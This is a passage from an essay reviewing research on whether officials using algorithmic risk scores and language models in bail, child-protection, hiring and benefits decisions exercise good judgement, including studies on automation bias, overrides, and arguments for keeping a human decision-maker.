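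The researchers could calculate the recommendation even in cases where the judge didn't see it. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| Recommendation | Judge set cash bail, advice hidden | Judge set cash bail, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

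The advice hardly changed the judge's overall severity, but it made some decisions harsher and others more lenient. The judge agreed with 69.9% of recommendations when they were hidden and 75.5% when they were shown, a difference of about one case in eighteen, which is more than chance would easily explain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen. Because the judge agreed with most recommendations without seeing them, an agency that counts agreement as obedience would greatly overestimate the effect of its software.

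To find out whether the advice made decisions more accurate, the researchers had to deal with the fact that nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. They count two kinds of mistake, which for missed hearings are:

mistakes = (signature bond, missed a hearing) + (cash bail, would have appeared)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number T would appear if given a signature bond. Without the advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 appear and 150 don't. Another T − 600 people would have appeared but were given cash bail, so the judge makes 150 + (T − 600) = T − 450 mistakes. With the advice, 605 appear and 140 don't, so the judge makes T − 465 mistakes. Because the researchers assigned cases at random, T should be about the same in both groups, so the advice has prevented about 15 mistakes, even though the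 total number of mistakes is unknown.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in mistakes of either kind. They also estimated a range for how the score would have done by itself. It would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, particularly on people who were not white. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. The score did worse partly because of where its designers set the threshold. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, and a harsher formula will usually impose more unnecessary bail. Whether the researchers prefer the judge or the score therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The evidence favours the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing.

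These results are interim, and the researchers offer them to illustrate their method. The design may also understate the effect of the advice. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases can learn roughly how it works and apply the same thinking to the other half, which would make the two groups look more alike.

### Deference and stereotypes

The evidence for automation bias is stronger outside the courts. Green describes London police who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a plainly wrong match. An officer looking at a possible match may know nothing else about the person, whereas a bail judge has a file, a hearing and years of habit to weigh against a score. Automation bias may therefore depend a good deal on how much the official knows independently of the machine.

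Researchers tested automation bias and selective adherence in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert. This is a narrow test of automation bias, because it can detect special trust in machines but not excessive trust in advice of any kind.

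A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and did not find this selective adherence. This version ran soon after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but there may be other reasons for the difference. The experiments give better evidence of selective adherence among the general public than among officials.

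If selective adherence occurs, an office can't remove it by making the score neutral. Suppose two claimants have the same score and the same recommendation to recover the debt. An official who checks the advice for one and accepts it without checking for the other still treats them differently.

### A change in what counts

What advice is about may change an official's decision, even when the official neither ignores the advice nor simply accepts it. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 people recruited online in the United States. About half dealt with bail and the rest with government loans for home improvements. Both decisions require people to balance risk against other concerns, such as a defendant's liberty or helping applicants on low incomes.

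If a score changes someone's decision, it may have changed their estimate of the risk or how much the risk matters to them. To tell these apart, Green and Chen asked a quarter of the participants to estimate risks and the rest to make decisions about the same people. Half of each group saw a score, given as a percentage with no recommendation. Green and Chen gave nobody both tasks, because being asked for an estimate might make a person think more about risk. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

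For bail, their results give two equations, in which r is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points:

without a score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r

with a score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r

When participants perceived a risk of 30%, their chance of detaining the defendant was about 28% without a score and 22% with one. At a perceived risk of 60%, it was about 70% without a score and 79% with one. Participants who saw a score were more lenient below a perceived risk of about 42% and harsher above it, so risk counted for more in their decisions. In simulations, this change reduced detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

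In the loan experiment, the scores lowered participants' average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen calculated that rejections would have fallen from about 22% to 15% if participants had given risk the same weight as they did without scores. Instead, rejections were about 23%. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without a score and 18.8% with one. Participants who saw a score didn't seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight, since they expressed less support for basing decisions on it than those who saw none.

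The loan results have another possible explanation. People who made estimates could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the score, while people who made decisions had no such bonus and may have paid the score less attention. Their own estimates of risk might then have stayed high, and they would have rejected about as many loans as before without giving risk any more weight. Green and Chen acknowledge that they could not directly measure how the decision-makers perceived risk, but argue that their data rule out some alternative explanations, such as scores merely making people more confident.

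The participants were also laypeople, who decided in minutes and answered to nobody. Green and Chen give reasons to expect similar behaviour from professionals, including an earlier experiment in which 340 judges chose sentences in invented cases. Seeing a risk assessment made these judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. That experiment didn't measure how the judges estimated risk, so the judges may have changed their estimates without changing their priorities.

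If officials respond like Green and Chen's participants, the benefits office could change its policy without anyone deciding to. The regulation requires officials to ask about hardship. A screen that shows the chance of rent arrears beside every name might lead them to ask mostly about arrears, even if the score is accurate and they override it whenever they like.

### Can people oversee a machine?

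Many governments rely on officials to catch a machine's errors and to consider what it leaves out. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight expected of them. People defer to wrong advice, reject correct advice, and give more weight to whatever the advice emphasises. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

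Green argues that part of the problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong. Checking a forecast can be harder than making one, especially if the official can't tell how the machine produced it. Green adds that oversight policies shift blame to lower-level staff. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators rather than their own decisions to sell and use the system.

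Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the evidence from courts differently and find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores or use them to avoid thinking. They think the tools have had at most modest effects, and that the declining influence of Virginia's scores should calm fears of automation bias. The small effect of the advice in Dane County also supports their view.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Green's conclusion covers both officials who defer too much to an algorithm and officials who override it badly. A judge who often overrides a score to detain people is a poor safeguard against harsh decisions, but she is not letting the machine decide. Whether her overrides improve decisions is a separate question from whether she weighs the case. Green's evidence is also mixed, since he cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,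 overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His review is most persuasive against the assumption that oversight works wherever a policy requires it.

Green doesn't want machines to decide alone either. Before agencies adopt a tool, he would require them to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. He also thinks better design could help. One promising method is to have officials make a preliminary decision before they see the advice. In the benefits office, an official who had already written "waive, because of her father" would at least have to notice if the score changed the decision.

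### Advice that comes with reasons

Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple scores. The Public Safety Assessment adds up a few facts with rounded weights, and COMPAS seems to work much like a weighted sum too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal justice agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, that used a more advanced machine-learning model for such forecasts. Older tools are still in use, but studies of them are a weak guide to what happens when a language model reads the whole file and drafts a decision.

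An official who receives a score must still write the reasons for the decision, but a language model can supply them. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li observed judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, who used language models in their work. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman report in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the judges first decided who should win and then asked the model to justify the decision. Liu and Li warned that judges can easily overlook errors in an argument that supports what they already think, even though deciding first seems to protect human judgement by giving the model no part in choosing the outcome.

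Nielsen and colleagues ask whether a judge who doesn't draft her own opinion is deciding at all. Lawyers have traditionally seen writing reasons as an important part of judging, since other people will examine and contest those reasons. An official at the benefits office might decide within a minute to recover the 900, then find while writing to the claimant that she can't explain why the father's illness made no difference. If a model writes two fluent paragraphs for her, she may never discover that she can't explain it. The Shenzhen research shows how this could happen, but observing one court can't establish how often it changes the result.

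If the official consults the model before deciding, its answer may influence her as any first suggestion can. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, where the judges are least sure and the models may be more likely to fail. They also criticize the chat window for showing one answer and hiding how much the answers can vary. Showing several answers side by side would at least let the official see that the model does not answer consistently, but it would help less if every answer contained the same mistake.

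### When a changed decision is lost judgement

Most of the court studies measure decisions and their outcomes, which show only indirectly how officials reached those decisions. An official might see the score, recheck the claimant's rent, realise that she has misread the file and change her mind. The machine has changed the result, but she has used her judgement well. Another official used to read every letter and usually recovered the money. Now he recovers it because he follows the instruction on his screen. His decisions look the same in the records, although he no longer weighs anything.

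Observation can reveal some of what the records miss. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings, under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny, cited risk scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. Court data would not show whether a judge detained someone because of a high score or cited the score to support a decision the judge already wanted to make. Public records of algorithms may not help much either. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the Canadian government's new AI register and found that the register obscures the discretion and training that staff need to use them.

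A more direct test would vary a fact that matters under the regulation but is missing from the score. The benefits office could give its officials invented files, half of which mention a dying father, and show the score with a random half of each kind. Suppose that without the score, officials waive the debt in 30% of the ordinary files and 60% of those that mention the father, or 45% overall. With the score, they waive it in 44% and 46%, again 45% overall. Officials who saw the score would have almost stopped taking the father's illness into account, but a manager who watched only the total would see no change.

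## Whether officials' departures from the machine's advice improve decisions

An official who weighs the father's illness will sometimes reject the machine's advice. If the circumstances a score leaves out matter as much as defenders of discretion believe, these overrides should improve decisions. Researchers have tested this with bail judges, child-protection staff and hiring managers, and the results are mixed.

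### Counting good and bad overrides

Suppose a machine gives advice in 1,000 yes-or-no cases and is right in 800. An official overrides it in 100 cases. In 60 of these the machine was wrong, so the official corrects an error. In the other 40 it was right, so the official creates one. The number of correct decisions is now

800 + 60 − 40 = 820

Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, although the official left 140 of the machine's 200 errors uncorrected. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them correct machine errors.

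Overriding the machine improves decisions only if it corrects more errors than it creates, which is hard when the machine is usually right. If the machine is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, an official who overrode 100 at random would correct about 20 errors and create about 80, leaving 740 correct decisions. An official whose 100 overrides corrected 40 errors would be twice as good as chance at spotting them, but would still lower the total to 780. Officials can therefore have real insight into the machine's weaknesses and still make decisions worse by overriding it too often.

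Overrides can be worth making even when most are mistaken, if the errors they prevent do more harm than the errors they cause. For example, if wrongly recovering a debt does twice as much harm as wrongly waiving one, officials who change "recover" to "waive" reduce harm overall as long as they are right in more than a third of cases.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The 62 judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

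A judge may override an algorithm simply because she wants to detain more people, which is not a mistake about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many people would have missed court or been arrested again had the court released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the researchers estimated how detained people would have behaved if released by comparing judges who saw similar defendants. Some of these judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For each range of scores, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against misconduct among the people they released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate misconduct for the whole group.

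About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 69% estimate is less certain (its standard error is 14 percentage points, versus 6 for the 90% estimate), but the overall misconduct rates are consistent with it. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The judges seem to have detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released.

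The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy, and they also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally. The researchers compared a "high-skill" group with judges who probably did worse. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its formula in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted much. They gave less weight to warnings from court staff, such as one about a threat to a victim, which predicted more. In a survey, the weaker judges ranked race and other demographic facts as more important than the better judges did, and put less emphasis on mental health, drug use and money.

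The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges did not react this way. These contrasts are only suggestive, because the "high-skill" group included any judge with more than about a one-in-ten chance of matching the algorithm.

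The results count strongly against the assumption that overrides bring in valuable context. But these judges had little context to draw on. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The law also let them consider a person's circumstances only as evidence of risk.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

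In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns a family's administrative records into a score from 1 to 20. A fault then gave the tool some wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history, so staff saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether staff could tell when a score was wrong.

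Staff were surprisingly good at noticing when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. They were less good at noticing scores that were too high. The tool flagged the families it scored as highest-risk for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

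These errors were unusual, however. Staff could open the records the tool had misread and see the history it had counted as zero. A missing entry is easier to notice than a bad forecast made from correct entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured the staff mainly against the corrected score, which is itself a forecast. The investigators' later decisions are better evidence. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others.

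A second group of researchers asked whether the staff's judgement affected racial disparities. When the county supplied corrected data, they redid their own earlier study, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give both sets of results. The corrected shares of children investigated are:

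| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The staff prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the gap stayed about the same as it had been. A smaller gap than the tool alone would have produced doesn't prove that the staff chose the right families, and the evidence on accuracy is fragile. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither was clearly more accurate. They also objected to the measure of accuracy, which counts events that the tool tries to predict, such as a child's removal from home. An investigation can itself lead to a removal,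 and the staff were not trying to predict one.

### A trial with 4,681 children

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided some of these problems by running a randomised trial in a Colorado county and measuring harm from hospital records. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random half of the families, the team could see a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history and left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

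Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also fell, by an amount that chance alone would produce just under 5% of the time. The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, since investigators found injuries on roughly 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores.

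The teams received a score without a recommendation, so the closest they came to overriding the tool was deciding not to investigate a child with the top score of 20. Children with that score later suffered far more harm than average when teams lacked the tool, but when teams had it, those they did not investigate fared only slightly worse than the average child. Grimon and Mills concluded that requiring teams to investigate every child with the top score would have helped little. They also estimated, using assumptions that favoured the score, that teams with the score did slightly better than the score would have done alone, though the difference was not statistically clear.

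### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Private employers face a similar choice. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, such as call-centre or data-entry work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay longer. Using the test raised the average stay by about 15%, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

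The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, and the researchers found no sign that these recruits made up for it by working faster. If managers made exceptions only because they had seen something promising in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

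Some of these exceptions may not have been real. The data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Discretion was also not assigned at random. Still, the result weakens the idea that meeting someone is enough to improve on a score.

### Why the results differ

| Who decided | What they knew beyond the score | Measure of success | Result |
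|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | A short written report | Missed hearings and new arrests | 90% did worse than the algorithm |
| Allegheny hotline staff | The call and the full records | Corrected score, cases opened | Staff caught many scores that were too low |
| Colorado teams | The new allegation | Hospital visits | Less harm with the score than without it |
| Hiring managers | Interviews and CVs | Length of stay | More exceptions went with shorter stays |

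The two results seem to conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The bail study compared people who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone, while the Colorado trial compared people who had a score with people who didn't. The judges might have done worse without their algorithm, and the Colorado teams did not clearly beat the most favourable estimate for the score alone. Both results are compatible with the view that a score helps people decide, but that they often lose some of the benefit by departing from it.

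Information probably explains part of the remaining difference. The Colorado designers deliberately left the allegation out of the score, so the teams knew what they had to add. A child with no history but a clear report of sexual abuse would get a low score, and anyone who had heard the report would know why to ignore the score. Hiring managers also had information from interviews, but perhaps much of it was a poor guide to who would stay.

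Time may matter too. The Colorado teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of the reports and had to agree before they acted. They could also correct one another, whereas a judge decides alone.

Differences in feedback are a less convincing explanation, because bail judges, recruiters and child-protection staff all get poor feedback. Judges hear about a release that ends in violence but never learn whether a person they detained would have come back to court, which could teach them to detain too many people. Recruiters seldom supervise the people they hire. Child-protection staff may hear nothing more about a family they decide not to visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the Allegheny staff benefited from having learned the work before the tool arrived. If so, their successors may be worse at catching its errors.

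The definition of success matters most for the benefits office. If an official waived the debt of a woman who would have kept paying her rent even without the waiver, the decision would count as wrong in a study of rent arrears, although the legal test under the regulation is hardship.

### Asking for reasons

Agencies often require written reasons for an override. Suppose that in the invented example this requirement discourages 30 of the 40 bad overrides and 10 of the 60 good ones. The number of correct decisions rises from 820 to 840. If it instead discourages 30 good overrides and 10 bad ones, the number falls to 800, the same as if officials never overrode the machine. The second outcome is a real risk because the best reasons for mercy can be hard to put on a form. Officials who have to justify only departures also have an incentive to agree with the machine when they are tired.

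Such a requirement in Kentucky didn't prevent the unequal overrides that Albright found. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court staff could recommend an override only in certain situations and with a supervisor's approval. Nearly all the overrides they recommended were harsher. The reasons they recorded contained useful information, but the weaker judges made poor use of it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

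### Sending the uncertain cases to people

An agency could instead let the machine decide easy cases and send the rest to officials. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two proposals of this kind. In one, a model learns when to pass a case to a person, taking into account both the model's accuracy and the person's. The other divides cases between the machine and people, and was more accurate than either alone when tested on medical diagnosis.

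Suppose the machine is confident in 800 of the 1,000 cases and gets 700 of them right. In the other 200 it gets 100 right, no better than a coin toss. If officials take over those 200 and decide 140 correctly, the total number of correct decisions rises from 800 to 840. Officials also have time to read each file properly because they handle only a fifth of the cases.

But 100 errors remain among the cases nobody reads. A machine can report high confidence because its data omit the fact that would have lowered it. When the Allegheny tool counted a family's history as zero, a low score could look clear. The woman's file might look equally clear if the form had no place for her father's illness. Sorting cases by the machine's confidence works best for close calls on recorded facts, and worst for the unrecorded circumstances that are the main reason for having an official.

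The staff's own doubts may be a better signal. In the Colorado trial, the score helped mostly in cases where the team's notes expressed uncertainty, about half the total. Sorting cases this way requires somebody to look at every case first, so it saves less money. The benefits office could reduce the cost by letting claimants ask for an official, though exhausted people may not ask.

### A limited number of exceptions

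A third design gives each official a fixed number of exceptions. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how an official should spend them. In their model, two households compete for one place in each period. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need, but an official can use an exception to give it to the other household if that one would benefit more. The official has K exceptions for T periods, and should use one when

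Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here Δ is the gain from making an exception now, τ is the number of periods left, counting this one, and k is the number of exceptions left. V is the total welfare the official can expect from the remaining periods. The right-hand side is therefore the expected loss of welfare from having one fewer exception to use later.

Take a simplified case in which an official can make one exception over two days, and each day has an even chance of offering a gain. If every gain is worth 100, keeping the exception for tomorrow is worth 50 on average, so the official should use it today if today offers a gain. Now suppose nine gains in ten are worth 20 and the tenth is worth 820. The average gain is still 100, so keeping the exception is still worth 50, but now the official should pass up a gain of 20 and save the exception for a possible emergency. How often the official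 should use an exception depends on whether a few cases have much more at stake than the rest. Pokharel and colleagues proved that multiplying all the gains by the same amount makes no difference.

Researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where staff chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. The staff had no algorithm and no fixed quota of exceptions. The researchers inferred a usual rule by fitting a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household, and treated every placement that differed from it as an override. When more households had recently left transitional housing, staff were less likely to choose shelter for a household that the inferred rule would have placed in transitional housing. The odds of an override were also about 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though a weekend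 backlog could explain that.

This modestly supports the idea that staff ration their exceptions. Some apparent overrides may have followed a usual practice that the tree didn't capture. The researchers also didn't test whether the overrides helped anyone.

A quota would work well only for officials who know which of their overrides are best. Suppose the official in the first example may override 50 cases instead of 100. If she keeps the 50 overrides she is surest of and 40 of them are right, the total is 830, compared with 820 without a limit. If she can't tell her good overrides from her bad ones, about 30 of the 50 will be right and the total falls to 810. A quota would also be hard to defend to a claimant who applied in December, after the official had used the last override on someone whose need was smaller.

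### Finding the exceptional case

Pokharel and colleagues assume that the official can see how much an exception would gain, but the bail and hiring studies call that ability into question. The other designs also depend on it, because someone has to recognise whether an official's written reason is good, and someone has to decide which signs of trouble should send a file to a person. An agency could write a rule for identifying exceptions, but applying that rule would again take judgement, as Kant's regress implies.

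Agencies can still find out who has this judgement, at least where later events reveal mistakes. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that earlier performance predicted later performance, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Years of experience, sex and political affiliation did not help identify the better judges, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. A court could therefore give more freedom to judges with a good record, but it would need many cases for each judge, since the researchers considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

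No later event will show whether the woman's debt should have been waived. The benefits office could instead ask several experienced officials to decide a sample of old files separately, without seeing the machine's advice or the original decision. Their majority view could be wrong, but the office could compare overrides with it. The sample would have to include files where the official had accepted the advice. Reviewing only overrides could uncover the 40 errors that the official in the first example introduced, but none of the 140 that she let pass.

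## Arguments for a human decision-maker at equal accuracy

Suppose the benefits office tests its officials in this way, includes a language model in the comparison, and finds that the model is right as often as the staff and costs far less. Anyone who still wants an official to decide has to explain what the woman nursing her father would lose if the model decided her case. Defenders of the claim of answerability usually say she would lose an explanation, a person who takes responsibility, or a hearing.

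### Reasons a claimant can understand

Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that the state owes people reasons because giving reasons treats people as able to understand and judge what the state does to them. They criticise the use of what they call inscrutable algorithms, whose predictions nobody can explain or check independently. An official who relies on one can tell someone that they must repay money but cannot explain why.

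Some defenders of such algorithms answer that the designers can explain how they built the system. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an official who refuses someone a benefit and, instead of giving a reason, describes how she was appointed, which laws empower her, and how carefully she avoids bias. All of this may be true, but the applicant still doesn't know why she refused the benefit.

Other defenders point out that the human brain is a black box too. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that this confuses causes with reasons. Suppose a lactose-intolerant man refuses cake because he wrongly believes it contains milk. A description of his neurons might explain what caused the refusal, but it would give others nothing to dispute. His belief about the milk is a reason, and someone who knows the recipe can correct it.

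This reply works only if people's stated reasons are usually the real ones. Volokh (2019) doubts that they are. He argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that judges often can't tell why they believed a witness, and that they write the explanation they hope will persuade. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes experiment responded to the defendant's character, which few judges would give as a legal ground. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that people sometimes give false reasons, but note that courts can look behind an official's account when there is strong evidence of bad faith, which is a real safeguard, although few people will go to court over a debt of 900.

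Sarid and Ben-Zvi also exempt models that people can interpret, so the argument doesn't apply to the invented arrears formula, whose weights anyone can read. They treat inscrutability as a drawback that greater accuracy or speed may outweigh. They worry more that these drawbacks add up. Max Weber, the German sociologist, thought modern people believed they could, if they wished, find out how the forces that govern them worked. Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that people would lose this belief if officials relied on inscrutable predictions in enough areas of life.

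The argument from reasons is a good objection to unexplained scores, but a weaker one to a language model that supplies reasons the claimant can check. If the model writes that her brother could share the nursing, she can reply that she has no brother. That gives her most of what she needs to contest the decision, even if the stated reason did not produce the result and she doesn't know what did.

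### A judge that only has to persuade

Volokh argues that a machine's stated reasons need not be the ones that produced its decision. He would test an AI judge only by its results. A panel of, say, ten retired judges would compare its opinions with those of ten human judges, without knowing which were which. If the machine's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human judge's, it would be good enough to decide cases. It would write the best opinion it could for every possible result and then choose:

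the result r for which P(M(r)) is highest

Here M(r) is the most persuasive opinion supporting r, and P is how persuasive the panel would find it. For the waiver, the machine would draft one letter that cancels the debt and one that demands payment. If it scored the first at 0.7 and the second at 0.6, it would cancel the debt. Volokh expects AI judges to explain more of their decisions than human judges do, because busy courts often rule on a motion in one line.

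He answers the demand for compassion in the same way. The panel could judge the decisions for compassion, and if the machine's were the most compassionate, it wouldn't matter that the machine felt nothing. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to be harsher, but not to someone who thinks the claimant is owed a person's attention whatever the result, because a test of results can't measure that attention.

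Persuasiveness is also an imperfect guide to whether a decision is right. The letter demanding payment might persuade partly because it leaves out a fact that weakens its case. Volokh relies on retired judges' long experience of resisting manipulation, and he would test fact-finding separately on cases where the truth is known. The panel would also need to read the whole file and the rejected letter to see what the winning letter had omitted.

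### Someone who takes responsibility

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm cannot exercise discretion. In McCann's account of Canadian public law, discretion is a duty as well as a power. Officials must form their own opinion on the facts of the case and commit themselves to what the law should mean for the person in front of them. An algorithm does not exercise discretion just because its results are random or unpredictable. Even if nobody could tell a machine's decisions from an official's, the machine would not have exercised discretion. McCann sees no problem with automating decisions that involve no discretion, such as British Columbia's lottery for moose-hunting permits, but holds that officials may use an algorithm only as a tool when a decision does involve discretion.

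This argument settles the matter partly by definition. Someone who prefers the machine can accept McCann's definition and still ask why the claimant should care. McCann has a good legal answer. A legislature that gives officials discretion expects them to use it, so an agency that hands the decision to a machine without permission restricts the discretion the legislature granted. But the legislature could give permission, which would remove this objection.

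McCann also argues on moral grounds that officials who deal with claimants can feel what is at stake, while those who design and buy the system never see its effects. One reply is to hold the designers and buyers responsible, since McCann lists adopting an algorithm, choosing a particular one and designing it among the decisions where people still exercise discretion. Making a minister answer for those choices might be fairer than blaming a clerk, the way Detroit's police chief blamed his investigators after the wrongful arrest.

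The minister could answer for the policy of using the model and tell a claimant that it is right nine times in ten. But he has never read her letter, so he can't defend the decision that she must pay. People accept this with income tax because the legislature has settled the formula for everyone. The legislature left "hardship" to be judged case by case, and if a machine decides, no person ever makes that judgement. This seems to be a real loss, though many claimants might accept it in return for a quicker decision. It is probably greater in sentencing, where the court also blames the offender on the public's behalf.

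### Being heard

A claimant can argue with a human official and may persuade them. Whether people feel unheard by a machine is partly an empirical question. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people generally saw human judges as fairer than AI judges. In some circumstances, however, they thought a hearing before an AI judge was no less fair than one before a human judge.

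Later research is also mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges, but more approval of them among racial and ethnic minorities. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker, and not because they feared human bias. Yet they rated decisions made by people more favourably than those made by the algorithm. Their ratings depended mainly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness, so a preference for one kind of decision-maker may not last once people see the result.

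Feeling heard may not require a human listener. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants gave interviews, voted or did both. They associated being heard with having a chance to speak and seeing how others used what they said, though one participant's answer depended on whether the decision went their way. A language model could let the claimant speak and show her how it took her father's illness into account. But explanations alone may not be enough. In *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'* (2018), Binns and colleagues found that people judging algorithmic decisions worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, and that no style of explanation was clearly best.

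*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Giving a person the final say closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions among White and conservative participants, and narrowed it among others. This happened even when the person barely scrutinised the recommendation.

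If people are satisfied by a judge who hardly looked at the case, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they were heard. An agency could then make its decisions seem fairer without making them any fairer. Public opinion still matters, and Volokh concedes that public opposition to AI judges may be reason enough not to have them, even if the objections are irrational. But that reason would no longer apply if the public came to accept them.

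### A right to a good machine

European data protection law gives people a right to avoid some fully automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) takes such a right to mean that a person must consider the case after the machine has classified it, because people already choose a system's data and goals. He finds no general justification for the right.

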